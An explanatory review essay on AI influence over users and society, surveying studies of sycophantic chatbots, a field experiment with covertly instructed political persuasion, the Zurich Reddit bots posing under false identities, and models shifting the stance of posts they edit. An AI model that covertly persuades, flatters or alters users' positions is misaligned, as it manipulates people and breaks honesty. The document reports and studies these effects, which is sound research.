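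These experiments had no neutral condition, because participants often took neutral replies as agreement. Disapproval could therefore account for part of the gap by making people more willing to apologize. The chatbot was instructed to flatter users, but it endorsed them about as often as commercial models did by default, so the experiment is closer to ordinary use than Teng's or Lyu's.

Although flattering chatbots agree with everybody, they push all their users away from making amends after a quarrel. Each side can ask a chatbot and be told that the other was at fault, and then neither apologizes.

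Repeated flattery from an assistant may also change what people want from one another. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports five studies with 3,075 people. Some participants talked to a flattering, neutral or challenging assistant every other day for three weeks, while others used none. Over that time, flattery made dealing with people seem like more work and less rewarding. If enough users felt this way, friends might come to expect agreement from each other instead of candor, though the studies measured users' attitudes, not their friends' expectations.

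### Lasting verdicts and passing priorities

Rahman and colleagues found the clearest incidental effect, a change in priorities that had largely disappeared by the next task. The effects on moral judgment that were still measurable two weeks after the conversations, in Teng's and Lyu's experiments, came from chatbots instructed to favor a side. The effects of flattery fall between incidental and instructed effects, because researchers set the chatbot's behavior but matched it to what commercial models already did. None of these experiments shows a lasting change in moral judgment from an assistant that wasn't instructed to favor a side.

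The tests, as well as the instructions, may explain why one study's effects lasted longer than the other's. Teng and Lyu retested people on the cases they had discussed, whereas Rahman and colleagues gave participants a new dilemma and new questionnaire items. People can remember their verdict on the teacher with the ruler long after the considerations behind it have stopped swaying them. Default conversations might therefore have a lasting effect on people's verdicts in the cases they discuss, even if their priorities soon return to normal. To find out, researchers would need to question the thinking partner's users again weeks later about both the old dilemma and a new one.

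## What weeks of everyday use do to political views

People who use an assistant at home choose what to talk about, unlike participants in most experiments, and the topic is usually not politics. A field experiment from the summer of 2026 shows how much this matters.

For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla built their own chatbot platform with web search, voice and file uploads, like commercial chatbots. They emailed nearly five million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and 4,423 enrolled. Participants could choose between two models, DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5. For four weeks the researchers paid them to do small tasks on the platform, such as planning a trip or checking a political claim, so they would get used to it and trust it.

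The researchers then randomly divided 3,160 of these people into three groups for eight weeks. In the covert group (1,422 people), the chatbot had hidden instructions to argue against each participant's existing view of universal basic income (UBI), a regular payment to everyone with no conditions attached. It was to do this in a sentence or two, at most once per conversation, and only when the conversation had already turned to a topic such as jobs or taxes. The instructions called for "a natural continuation, not a lecture". The control group (1,106 people) and the third group (632 people) used the same chatbot without these instructions. In the final survey, the third group also had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view of UBI, while the other two groups chatted about autumn.

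The researchers picked UBI to give covert persuasion a good chance of working. Few Americans have firm views on it, politicians of both parties have endorsed similar ideas, and it relates to everyday worries about work and money. They also paid participants $4 for each week in which they had at least ten conversations.

Eight weeks of covert argument shifted opinions on universal basic income by 0.034 standard deviations toward the position the chatbot argued for, with a 95 percent interval from about 0 to 0.069. That is a twentieth of a point on a five-point scale and only just distinguishable from zero. The single open conversation shifted opinions by 0.36 standard deviations, or about half a point. The covert effect showed no sign of growing across seven surveys during the eight weeks.

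### Two mentions in 65 conversations

People in the covert group had about 65 conversations each, and UBI came up in roughly two of them. After five weeks, only a third of the group had seen it mentioned. Velez and colleagues then added an economics story to all three groups' daily news digests and suggested economic topics on the home page. By the end, only 60 percent of the covert group had seen a mention. They estimate that reaching that share without these changes would have taken eleven more weeks.

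Most political topics would have given the chatbot even fewer openings. On the platform, 1.8 percent of conversations featured economic problems and 4.5 percent featured everyday questions about money and work, while 0.3 percent featured immigration and 0.04 percent featured abortion. But openings may become more common just before a vote. *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude* (2026) found that Americans ask Claude about politics more often near elections, though they mostly want information rather than recommendations.

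The covert effect was small only partly because the chatbot rarely argued its assigned side. The instructions caused about half of the covert group to hear this argument, so the average effect on those people was about twice the overall one, or 0.068 SD, which is still less than a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. Participants whose earlier conversations had offered the most openings heard the argument more than twice as often as those with the fewest, but their opinions shifted no more. Another likely reason for the small effect is that the chatbot said so little about UBI. When it raised the subject, the sentences that named UBI typically totaled 54 words, compared with 212 in the open conversation.

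Timing also favored the open conversation, because people gave their opinions as soon as it ended, whereas someone in the covert group might have last seen UBI mentioned weeks earlier. The covert effect was 0.099 SD among people who had a conversation with an opening for UBI in the 24 hours before the final survey, and 0.059 SD among those who had one in the previous seven days. These people were not a random sample, but the pattern is what one would expect if the effect faded within days. The researchers had planned another survey four weeks later but dropped it because the covert effect was so small, so nobody knows how much of the 0.36 SD would have lasted.

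An earlier test on the same platform suggests that hidden instructions can temporarily shift opinions when the topic does come up. In the third week of the familiarization period, the researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot. For about half of them, the chatbot had hidden instructions to argue that social media is good for mental health. For the others, it had instructions to give a balanced account. The favorable version shifted opinions by 0.168 SD relative to the balanced one. The difference fell to 0.101 SD three weeks later. It was 0.03 SD, no longer distinguishable from zero, by the final survey, about nine weeks after the researchers had removed the instructions. The researchers had not preregistered this test.

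The effect on one of the five survey items faded more slowly than most. Eight weeks after the first survey, people who had used the favorable version were still about 0.1 SD less inclined to agree that scientists consider social media harmful. Norms depend on beliefs like this one about what other people think, although most social media users don't worry about scientists' disapproval.

About three fifths of the shift in the test remained after three weeks, which also gives a rough estimate of how much of an effect survives until the next exposure. If that rate held, and someone had a similar conversation every three weeks without tiring of the message, the total shift would level off at 0.168/(1 − 0.6), or about 0.42 SD. The weekly UBI surveys showed no such build-up, but they are weak evidence against it because the exposure was only a couple of brief asides in two months.

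### Why laboratory persuasion is hard to find elsewhere

Chatbots can be very persuasive when people give them their full attention. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared several leading models with human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations, most of them about British policy questions. The persuaders included professional canvassers and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, had three weeks' notice and about eight hours of paid preparation, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters shifted opinions by 8.3 points out of 100 compared with a chat on a neutral subject, and the models shifted them by 4.6 points more.

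The models' advantage seems to come from the amount of information they provide. Their replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the models to human length and speed, the models no longer had an advantage over the debaters, who had received extra coaching by then. The number of checkable claims in a conversation, accurate or not, was closely correlated with how far opinions moved. This may help explain why one or two sentences about UBI in a conversation about something else had so little effect.

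Most of the effect also wore off. When Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed 2,782 of the participants again five to ten months later, the models' effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. If the effect of the open UBI conversation faded as much, it would fall from 0.36 SD to about 0.05 SD, close to the effect of the covert remarks on the people who heard them. The topics and scales differ, so this is only a rough comparison, but the tenfold gap between open and covert persuasion may exist largely because the open effect was measured before it had faded.

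In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) looks for signs of this persuasive power in the 2026 midterm elections and finds almost none. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated ads. Republicans accounted for about 90 percent of that, yet polls in key races underestimated the Democrats by about four points. When one campaign used chatbots to text voters, only 1.7 percent of those targeted replied.

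The election results are weak evidence because AI-generated ads differ from conversations and polls can miss by four points for many reasons. The reply rate is more informative. Even if everyone who replied had shifted by the full 12.9 points, the average shift across all the targeted voters would have been about 0.2 points. A chatbot could therefore be as persuasive as the laboratory results suggest and still have no visible effect on an election.

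Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, likewise thinks that getting someone's attention is harder than persuading them. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, goes further and ranks current AI between an average person and an average professional at persuasion, giving more weight to its apparently small effects in the world than to experiments. This disagreement is partly about definitions. Linch counts winning attention and building relationships as persuasion, while Hackenburg's team gave every persuader a listener, so none had to win attention first.

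Linch also describes a case in which persuasion worked outside the laboratory. Researchers in Zurich secretly used GPT-4o to write comments for accounts on a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds, and the accounts did better at this than about 98 percent of the forum's users. The accounts also used false identities, including one of a trauma counselor. But the people they answered had chosen the topic and wanted to hear the other side, so the accounts didn't have to win their attention or find an occasion to argue.

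A company with a popular assistant already has its users' attention, unlike a campaign texting strangers. But it lacks openings to persuade them, and creating more loses some goodwill. People in Velez and colleagues' covert group rated the chatbot as slightly more biased than the control group did (by 0.12 SD) and were slightly less willing to keep using it or recommend it (by 0.11 SD each), although they did not send detectably fewer messages. A company that argued harder or more often would probably lose more goodwill.

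### From a small average to numbers of people

Suppose that opinions on a policy follow a bell curve, with half the population on each side of the midpoint. If everyone moves in the same direction by a small amount *d*, measured in standard deviations (SD), the share who cross the midpoint is about 0.4 × *d*, because 0.4 is the height of the curve at its center. For 0.034 SD, that is 1.4 percent, or 1.4 million people in a population of 100 million. That shift would turn a tied referendum into a win by 51.4 to 48.6.

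Velez and colleagues also counted support for a universal basic income of $1,500 a month as a yes vote and every other answer as a no.

| | Average shift | Bell-curve estimate of people crossing, per 100 million | Measured change in votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks of covert argument | 0.034 SD (0 to 0.069) | 1.4 million (0 to 2.8 million) | 1 point (−1.6 to 3.7) |
| One open conversation | 0.36 SD (0.305 to 0.412) | 14 million (12 to 16 million) | 21 points (16.9 to 24.9) |

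The measured covert effect is consistent with the estimate, but also with no effect or a small one in the opposite direction. For the open conversation, the bell curve gives a figure well below the measured one. Answers on a five-point scale cluster at five values, and many people may have been close to the line between yes and no, which could explain the difference.

The number who cross also depends on how evenly people are split at the start. A shift of 0.034 SD moves 1.2 percent of people across the midpoint if the split is 70 to 30, but only 0.6 percent if it is 90 to 10. Those who cross were already nearly undecided, so a million votes could change without anyone's views changing much.

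Applying the estimate to 100 million real users would also require them all to use the assistant about as much as these paid participants did, and the chatbot to push them all in one direction. In the experiment, the chatbot argued for UBI with opponents and against it with supporters. The effect was 0.057 SD for opponents and 0.022 SD for supporters. Nobody measured what happens to people whose views the chatbot reinforces, who would be a large part of any real audience. The estimate also excludes people whom users influence in turn, and it doesn't settle whether shifts too small to notice in any individual can add up to a wrong.

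### The lean that every group received

All three groups used DeepSeek and Claude for the same eight weeks. If these models' ordinary answers lean one way on work, welfare or any other topic, the control group saw that lean too, so the comparison cancels it out. The 0.034 SD is therefore the effect of adding one instruction about one policy, not the effect of using a chatbot for eight weeks, which could be larger, smaller or in another direction.

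A default lean also doesn't depend on a particular topic coming up. A preference for candor over tact can affect every email a model drafts, whereas the covert instructions affected about one conversation in thirty. But a habit of tone contains no argument, and the UBI results suggest that more exposure to a weak message doesn't necessarily produce a larger shift. The experiment can't show which consideration matters more.

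A default lean may also be harder to detect. Velez and colleagues suggest that independent auditors could detect covert persuasion by checking whether a chatbot starts giving more politicized answers to the same questions. This would catch an instruction added later, but not a lean the model had from its release.

To measure a default lean, researchers could randomly assign people to use different companies' models, or none, for several months, and then ask them about many subjects, including what they think other people expect of them. Comparing the models with each other would reveal only how they differ. Detecting a lean they all share would require a comparison with people who use no chatbot, and even those people read emails and articles that chatbots helped write.

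## How model wording enters human speech and writing

A chatbot's influence on people who don't use it is easiest to trace in vocabulary, because early versions of ChatGPT used some words far more often than people did, and text written with chatbots is now common online.

In the Pew Research Center study *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (2026), Bestvater, Smith and colleagues ran a detection program on 10,000 English-language webpages from July 2026 and found signs of AI authorship on 10 percent of them. The share was over a third among pages dated after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, but this figure is less certain because only 10 to 15 percent of pages had publication dates the researchers could find, and these were not a random selection. The program also makes mistakes, since it flagged about 1 percent of .com pages from 2021, before ChatGPT existed. By 2026 it flagged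 about 9 percent of .com pages, but still only about 1 percent of .edu and .gov pages.

Bestvater and colleagues also counted 27 words and phrases typical of AI, such as "delve" and "tapestry". On pages from after ChatGPT's release, their frequency rose from 12 to 26 per 10,000 words between early 2023 and 2026. But this doesn't show that people have adopted the words, since someone can paste a paragraph containing "delve" into an email without ever saying it. Unscripted speech is a better test because speakers have to find their words on the spot.

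### Tracking words in podcasts

Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, looked for ChatGPT's vocabulary in podcasts. The July 2026 version of their study covers English-language episodes from 2017 to April 2026. They kept only episodes in which at least two speakers took turns and which a classifier trained on human ratings labeled spontaneous. That left 824,634 episodes, or about 737,000 hours of talk.

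To identify the words ChatGPT favors, the researchers had three of its early models polish, improve or clarify human-written scientific abstracts. Each word's score is the natural logarithm of its odds after editing minus the logarithm of its odds before, where the odds are *p*/(1 − *p*) and *p* is the share of abstracts containing the word. A word found in 1 in 1,000 original abstracts and 50 in 1,000 edited ones would score about 4, meaning that editing multiplied its odds by more than 50. "Delve" scored above 4, the highest of any word.

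Words go in and out of fashion even without chatbots, so simply comparing speech before and after ChatGPT's release could mislead. The researchers therefore built a synthetic control, an estimate of how often people would have said a word if ChatGPT had never come out. For "delve", they took the 100 other words whose use had followed the most similar path over the six years before the release. They found the weighted mixture of these words that best reproduced the path of "delve", then followed that mixture after the release. They excluded close synonyms, which might become rarer as "delve" became more common, and words that ChatGPT over- or underused.

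Between 13 and 18 months after ChatGPT's release, "delve" appeared in 44 percent more science and technology podcast episodes than the synthetic control predicted (95 percent interval 22 to 63 percent). The rise was smaller or absent elsewhere, and it did not last.

| Podcasts | "Delve" against the estimate, months 13 to 18 | Last six months of data |
|---|---|---|
| Science and technology | +44% | −15% |
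| Education | +32% | −11% |
| Business | +31% | −30% |
| Sample across all categories | +9% | −35% |
| Sports | −7% | – |

The rise in science and technology was probably not a coincidence. When the researchers repeated the analysis on each of the 100 comparison words, as if ChatGPT had favored it, none departed from its estimate as sharply as "delve". Other words that ChatGPT used heavily also spread. Of the 36 highest-scoring words, 28 became more common relative to their estimates and 8 became less common. The change was clear for 13 of the rises and 2 of the falls. When the researchers repeated the analysis as if ChatGPT had been released in earlier months, they found no such acceleration. Some speakers may have said "delve" only to joke about chatbots, but that would not explain why the other words spread.

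People did not always take up words that the model strongly preferred, though. "Underscore" had the second-highest score but clearly declined in science and technology podcasts, perhaps partly because people there also use it as the name of the "_" character. Words that ChatGPT avoids did not become rarer in speech either.

### Why "delve" fell

The use of "delve" peaked around the middle of 2024. By then, people had begun to talk about the word as a sign of chatbot writing, and OpenAI had just made GPT-4o, a newer model that used "delve" less, free to use. When models edited abstracts from arXiv, an online archive of scientific papers, GPT-3.5-turbo multiplied the odds of "delve" by about 380, GPT-4-turbo by 100 and GPT-4o by 40. GPT-5 multiplied them by 0.7, so it uses the word less than human authors do.

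The change in models does not fully explain the fall. GPT-4o still had a strong bias toward "delve" when the decline began. If people had only encountered the word less often, they would presumably have returned to their old habits, but their use of it fell below the estimate of normal use. GPT-5's bias against the word may have contributed, but only after that model's release in August 2025. Yakura and colleagues suggest that speakers also started avoiding the word because it might make them sound like a chatbot. This seems likely, although the podcast data do not show why people stopped using the word, and the estimate of normal use becomes less reliable the further it extends past 2022.

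If that explanation is right, the fall of "delve" is closer to a norm than its rise, which was only what Bicchieri calls a custom. People who avoid a word because listeners might think less of them are responding to what others expect. The model's frequent use of such words would have helped create a norm against them. That norm could disadvantage people who used the word before ChatGPT did, or who rely on a chatbot to write in a second language.

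"Boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" have stayed above their estimates. GPT-5 no longer overuses most of ChatGPT's signature words, so some of them may now persist in speech without models reinforcing them. Perhaps fewer listeners recognize these three as chatbot words, although all three are on Bestvater and colleagues' list. People can only avoid a pattern they have noticed. They can easily notice an unusual verb, but a habit of treating one consideration as more important than another has no such obvious sign.

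### Picking up words in one conversation

The podcasts cannot show where speakers got their words. A host may have picked up "showcase" from ChatGPT or from a guest who used it. Yakura and colleagues therefore had 496 people play a picture-guessing game with a chatbot. The chatbot described one of six images using words from pairs such as "mug" and "cup" or "fix" and "repair". The researchers randomly assigned which word of each pair it used. After each guess, participants described the target image aloud.

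Next, participants spent three minutes on arithmetic and visual puzzles. They then described new images for an imagined future player, with no chatbot present. They used the chatbot's word 58 percent of the time and the alternative 23 percent of the time. When they later had to choose between the two words, they preferred the chatbot's 63 percent of the time. Only 15 people had noticed anything about the chatbot's vocabulary.

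So a short conversation with a chatbot can change a person's choice of words without their noticing. People also adopt each other's words, and the researchers describe the chatbot's effect as similar in size to those in studies of human dialogue.

The experiment ended minutes after the game, so the effect may be brief. Participants already knew both words in each pair, and choosing "mug" over "cup" is easier than adopting an unfamiliar word. The podcast results suggest that some words can stay in use much longer, but those speakers may have encountered them repeatedly.

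### Writing that becomes more alike

Homogenization, a fall in the variety of what people write, say or think, can occur even if no particular word becomes popular. Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025) examined over 880,000 texts for *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, which *Nature Human Behaviour* published in August 2026. The study's best-known result, a 21 to 50 percent fall in the variance of writing complexity, comes from a rewriting experiment on a small part of these texts.

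For that experiment, the researchers had GPT-3.5, Llama 3 and Gemini Pro polish 1,000 Reddit stories and 1,000 arXiv abstracts from before ChatGPT's release. In the main results, variance fell by 21 to 50 percent in nine of the twelve combinations of model, instruction and type of text. It fell by less in two, and rose by 23 percent in one, where Llama 3 corrected the grammar of abstracts. Because variance is calculated from squared distances from the average, a fall of 21 to 50 percent means a fall of about 11 to 29 percent in the standard deviation. The rewritten texts largely kept their content, with 87 percent scoring above 0.95 against their originals on a measure of similarity in meaning where 1 is the maximum.

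Outside the experiment, the evidence is less clear. Sourati and colleagues tracked Reddit stories, local news articles and arXiv abstracts from 2018 onward and found that variance declined in all three after ChatGPT's release. They describe both an immediate and a gradual drop, but their estimates show an immediate drop only in the news articles. The amount of AI text predicted later variance in the stories and abstracts, but not in the news articles. Variance in the abstracts was already falling before ChatGPT's release, and afterward it fell almost three times as fast. The collections also mix human and AI writing, so variance could fall because they contain more AI texts, even if people who write unaided are as varied as before.

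Rewriting by a language model can also move everyone's writing in the same direction. Sourati and colleagues trained programs to predict writers' traits from their original texts, then tested the programs on the rewritten versions. The programs were less accurate on the rewrites, and their errors skewed toward classifying writers as older, male, Democratic, more concerned with morality and less empathetic. Some of the loss in accuracy may come from an unfamiliar style, because the programs were trained only on unedited writing. That would not necessarily make the writers harder for a friend to recognize.

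A model's suggestions can also make writers from different cultures sound more alike. In Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha's *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (2024), 60 Indians and 58 Americans wrote in English about a favorite food, celebrity and festival, and drafted an email asking their boss for leave. Some wrote unaided, and others had suggestions from GPT-4o, which the researchers had not told to favor any culture. GPT-4o's first suggestion was always Christmas for the festival and pizza or sushi for the food.

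The average similarity between Indian and American texts was 0.48 without AI suggestions and 0.54 with them. The suggestions moved Indian writing toward unaided American writing more than they moved American writing toward unaided Indian writing. The researchers also trained a program to tell the two groups' writing apart. On the leave emails, which contain few obvious cultural references, it was right for 83 percent of those written without AI and 60 percent of those written with it. Always guessing "Indian" would have been right for 55 percent of the AI-assisted emails.

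Unaided essays on Diwali often described worship and its religious meaning, while those written with suggestions focused more on sweets, gifts and family gatherings. There is weaker evidence that suggestions changed which subject people chose. Three of 24 unaided Indians wrote about Christmas, compared with five of 36 who had suggestions, almost the same share. The statistical tests on similarity also overstate certainty, because they treat thousands of pairs of essays as independent when the essays come from only about a hundred people.

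The suggestions supplied about half the text in the Indian participants' essays, and Agarwal and colleagues did not ask the participants to write again without the assistant. The experiment therefore shows how people write with an assistant, but not how they write afterwards. A follow-up test without the assistant would help show whether people keep using a model's wording when they write on their own, as podcasts do for speech.

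### Moral emphasis in rewritten text

Rewriting a text can change which moral concerns stand out. In *Exploring LLMs' Ability to Spontaneously and Conditionally Modify Moral Expressions*, Greco, La Cava and colleagues (2025) had twelve small open models revise, rewrite or continue about 21,000 tweets, Reddit posts and passages from news articles. A scoring program then rated how strongly each text expressed five moral concerns: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity.

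When models revised or rewrote a text, they barely changed the overall strength of its moral language, but they did change the ranking of the five moral concerns. On average, roughly one or two of the ten possible pairs switched order. For example, an appeal that emphasized fairness more than loyalty might emphasize loyalty more after the rewrite. Some of these reversals may mean little, because even a switch between two nearly equal scores counts, and a text may barely mention either concern.

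Continuing a text had a larger effect. The models strengthened most of the moral concerns already present and introduced some, mainly authority and loyalty, into texts that had expressed none. This matters for autocomplete, which also continues a user's text, although this experiment had no user to reject the models' suggestions.

Using a model in another language does not reliably protect local moral views from the model's bias. In *Multilingual Large Language Models and cultural diversity*, Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026) put 13 questions from two international surveys to GPT-4o-mini in the languages of the countries surveyed. The model rated how justifiable acts such as divorce, tax cheating and political violence are, on a scale from 1 to 10. Its answers varied by language, but they matched public opinion best in English-speaking and Western European countries. They also differed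 less between Western and non-Western countries than the survey responses did.

The model's answers condemned tax cheating and bribery almost everywhere, more strongly than most populations' answers did. Its answers on divorce, abortion and homosexuality stayed close to the Western range, while those on political violence differed more between countries than people's own answers did. Vicario and colleagues describe the model as stricter than non-Western populations on divorce and similar questions, but this is hard to reconcile with their finding that its answers cluster around the more permissive Western ones. The study tested only one model, by asking it for numbers on a scale. It did not measure whether people who talk to the model in Hindi or Arabic come to share its views.

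### From changed words to changed thought

Some researchers expect people's thinking to become more alike along with their language. USC Dornsife's *AI is changing more than your writing* summarizes an opinion piece in which Yalda Daryani and colleagues argue that chatbots may be standardizing how people reason as well as how they write. Sourati, who co-wrote that piece, and his colleagues suggest something similar in the study of 880,000 texts, citing George Orwell's *1984*, in which a government shrinks the language to narrow thought. Neither the opinion piece nor the study tests whether people who adopt a model's wording begin to think differently.

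Counting words is an unreliable way to measure changes in opinion. Someone who says "delve into" instead of "explore" has probably not changed their mind about anything, and the rewritten texts kept most of their meaning even as their style converged. A model can also change what people think without leaving any of its words in their writing. In Jakesch and colleagues' autocomplete experiment, participants who accepted none of the assistant's suggestions still shifted toward its opinion.

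A link is more plausible when two words for the same thing carry different judgments. "Tax relief" suggests that tax is a burden and "tax cut" does not, whereas "mug" and "cup" carry no such difference. Researchers could adapt the picture game to test this. A chatbot would give everyone the same facts but use one of two loaded terms, and researchers would later record which term people used and what they thought of the policy. Researchers could also use Yakura and colleagues' podcast data to check whether such terms have already spread in speech. The study measured changes in 3,535 word stems but did not sort them by moral content.

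Changed wording might also affect norms without changing the writer's mind. A woman who accepts a few suggestions about Diwali may remain as devout as before, but her readers learn about sweets and presents and not about the goddess. If most accounts they read are like this, they may come to think of the festival as secular and find a religious account unusual. Agarwal and colleagues did not test this possibility, because they did not show the essays to readers.

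## How small shifts add up across a population

A language model can influence people who have never used a chatbot. Someone might read a colleague's post that a model has edited, take it for the colleague's own view, and shift her own opinion slightly. Röttger and colleagues measured this effect by having 7,996 British readers read political paragraphs that other people had written with or without AI help. The AI-assisted paragraphs moved readers toward the position they argued for by 1.4 points more, on a 100-point scale, than the unaided ones did. The difference was 2.9 points when AI had greatly changed how the writer came across, but there was no detectable difference when AI had changed this only a little.

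These readers also write posts that other people read. Nobody has measured the total effect in a real population, so researchers estimate it with opinion dynamics, which are mathematical models of how people influence one another's opinions. To build such a model, they first need to know how an AI changes a single post.

### Nine models told to keep the meaning

In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) had nine language models improve people's tweets or turn one-sentence arguments into posts. The texts covered 13 contested topics, including abortion, gun control and nuclear energy. The models came from five families, including Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma, and the researchers instructed them to keep "the user's voice and meaning". A program then scored each text from 0 (against) to 1 (in favor) by comparing it with texts whose position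 was known.

All nine models shifted posts in a consistent direction on most topics. Gemma 3 12B, for example, made tweets more favorable to abortion, feminism, Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump, and less favorable to atheism. Since the tweets became more favorable to both Clinton and Trump, part of the shift probably reflects a tendency toward positive wording rather than a political position. Röttger and colleagues likewise found that AI help made writers seem 9.6 points more optimistic on a 100-point scale.

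The main results exclude posts that changed sides, because a user would probably reject them. Such changes were common, though, and mostly went in the direction the model leaned. The table shows the percentage of tweets that changed sides on two topics, for five of the nine models.

| Model | Feminism: against → in favor | Feminism: in favor → against | Atheism: against → in favor | Atheism: in favor → against |
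|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 60.8 | 0.4 | 1.3 | 19.3 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 59.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 | 19.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.7 | 1.2 | 1.9 | 17.3 |
| Qwen3 8B | 30.0 | 1.3 | 1.9 | 4.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 18.8 | 0.9 | 3.6 | 1.5 |

Some of these changes look like misread sarcasm. One tweet described cracking summer ice as "SO ALARMING" and had a hashtag calling climate change a hoax. Ministral rewrote it as an earnest warning about Arctic ice, with a hashtag calling for climate action.

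The scoring program was also right only about 82 percent of the time on feminism. The researchers used only tweets whose original position the program had identified correctly, so any later mistake counts as a change of sides. But random mistakes would go in both directions, and nearly all the changes on feminism went one way. Tone is a more serious problem. If tweets against feminism tend to be ruder than tweets for it, the program may mistake a politely rewritten tweet for a favorable one even though its position is the same. When Tsirtsis and colleagues told Gemma to hold conservative or liberal views, the scores moved accordingly, so the program does detect real leans. But they did not have people check the scores, so it is unclear how much of each shift a reader would notice.

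### Rival models with similar leans

Tsirtsis and colleagues found that models from different families leaned in largely similar directions, perhaps because developers train them on much the same internet text. If their leans differed, their effects on the public would partly cancel. For *IssueBench* (2025), Röttger, Hinck and colleagues combined thousands of realistic writing requests with 212 political issues to produce 2.49 million prompts. The models they tested had "strikingly similar biases" on the vast majority of the issues.

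Similar leans appear when a writer has already finished a draft and wants only corrections. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) used 86 essays on self-driving cars that students wrote in 2021, before ChatGPT, and revised after feedback from an expert. The researchers gave the same drafts and feedback to models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, then compared the revisions using a program that represents similar meanings as nearby points. The students' changes were small and went in many directions. All three models made larger changes in a common direction, often toward support for self-driving cars, and sometimes altered the conclusion even when told to correct only the grammar. The study covered only one topic, and the common direction may include style as well as opinion.

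Switching to another company's assistant may therefore weaken a lean without reversing it. GPT-5.6 Luna moved less than a third as many tweets to the feminist side as Gemma did. But it was the only model in the table that moved more tweets toward atheism than away from it.

Asking a model for its opinion is a poor way to predict these edits. The correlation between models' stated opinions and the lean of their edits was only moderate (0.41). On atheism, models stated favorable opinions but tended to shift posts against it.

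### From one edit to a whole network

The network model in Tsirtsis and colleagues extends one that the sociologist Noah Friedkin and the mathematician Eugene Johnsen published in 1990. In each round, a person's opinion is a weighted average of a fixed starting view and the opinions that other people seem to hold, judging by their posts. An AI edits every post before anyone reads it. Opinions run from 0 (against) to 1 (in favor), and the model uses these quantities:

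- *x*ᵢ(0) is person *i*'s starting view, and *x*ᵢ(*t*) is that person's opinion in round *t*.
- λ is the weight people give to their starting view, between 0 and 1.
- *W*ᵢⱼ is the share of *i*'s attention that goes to person *j*. Each person's shares add up to 1.
- *m* is the share of a writer's opinion that survives editing, between 0 and 1.
- ν is the AI's neutral point, the one opinion that its editing leaves unchanged.

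Editing turns an opinion *x* into *f*(*x*) = *mx* + (1 − *m*)ν, so it pulls every post toward ν. The next round's opinion is then

*x*ᵢ(*t* + 1) = λ*x*ᵢ(0) + (1 − λ) Σⱼ *W*ᵢⱼ *f*(*x*ⱼ(*t*)).

If the AI edited everybody's starting view once, the average post would differ from the average starting view, x̄, by (1 − *m*)(ν − x̄). This is the one-off bias. Once people have influenced one another for many rounds, the average opinion has shifted by the one-off bias times

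(1 − λ) / (λ + (1 − λ)(1 − *m*)).

This multiplier is exact if everyone has the same λ and exerts as much total influence as they receive. The second condition holds for friends who influence each other equally, but not for a celebrity with a million followers.

Suppose λ is 0.3, *m* is 0.8, ν is 0.7 and the average starting view is 0.4. The one-off bias is 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06. Readers give other people's posts a weight of 0.7, so the average opinion first rises by 0.7 × 0.06 = 0.042. People then write from their changed opinions. Editing preserves 80 percent of the rise and readers take up 70 percent of that, which adds 0.56 × 0.042, or about 0.024. Each round adds 56 percent of what the previous one added, so the total rise approaches 0.042/(1 − 0.56), or about 0.095. This is the one-off bias times a multiplier of 0.7/0.44, or about 1.59.

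A network can also dampen a bias. The multiplier exceeds 1 only if *m*(1 − λ) is greater than λ, which in this example requires λ to be below about 0.44. The multiplier is 3.2 if people give their starting view a weight of 0.1, and 0.83 if they give it a weight of 0.5.

Weaker leans have larger multipliers. If editing preserved 98 percent of each opinion, the one-off bias would be only 0.006, but the multiplier would be 2.2. No multiplier can move the average opinion past the AI's neutral point, so a lean close to what the public already thinks can't move it much, no matter how often people repeat it.

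In this example, opinions settle at an average of about 0.495, just on the "against" side of the midpoint, but the average edited post scores 0.536, on the "in favor" side. Readers would see a public that leans in favor, while the people writing the posts lean very slightly against. Because norms depend on beliefs about other people, this false impression could change a norm by more than the change in private opinions would suggest. The false impression would also arise before private opinions shift, because the first edited posts average 0.46 while their writers still average 0.4.

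### Eighty thousand simulated users

Tsirtsis and colleagues next simulated a real Twitter network of about 81,000 users and 1.8 million follower links. A randomly chosen share of users had Gemma edit all their posts, and the edits followed the curves from the editing test instead of a straight line. In the main version, 40 percent of users started out in favor of abortion. Without AI, the average opinion stayed against abortion. The average moved further toward "in favor" as more users had AI edit their posts.

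With 60 percent of users relying on AI, the final shift was up to 8.9 times the one-off bias. This is the largest ratio across many combinations of λ and starting opinions, not a typical result. Under the simpler formula, a multiplier that high requires a λ of about 0.1 or less, which means people give almost all the weight to what others post. The ratio can also be large because the one-off bias is tiny.

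The simulation assumes that the same people use the same AI for every post indefinitely, but real use is less constant. For more than two years, LinkedIn offered its users a button for improving posts, but it withdrew the button in 2026. The simulation also leaves out people's reactions against posts that sound machine-written, as podcasters may have had to "delve", and competing influence from news, campaigns and differently biased models. Each of these factors would probably reduce the effect. On the other hand, edits in the simulation affect only readers, whereas the autocomplete experiments suggest that they may also influence the writer.

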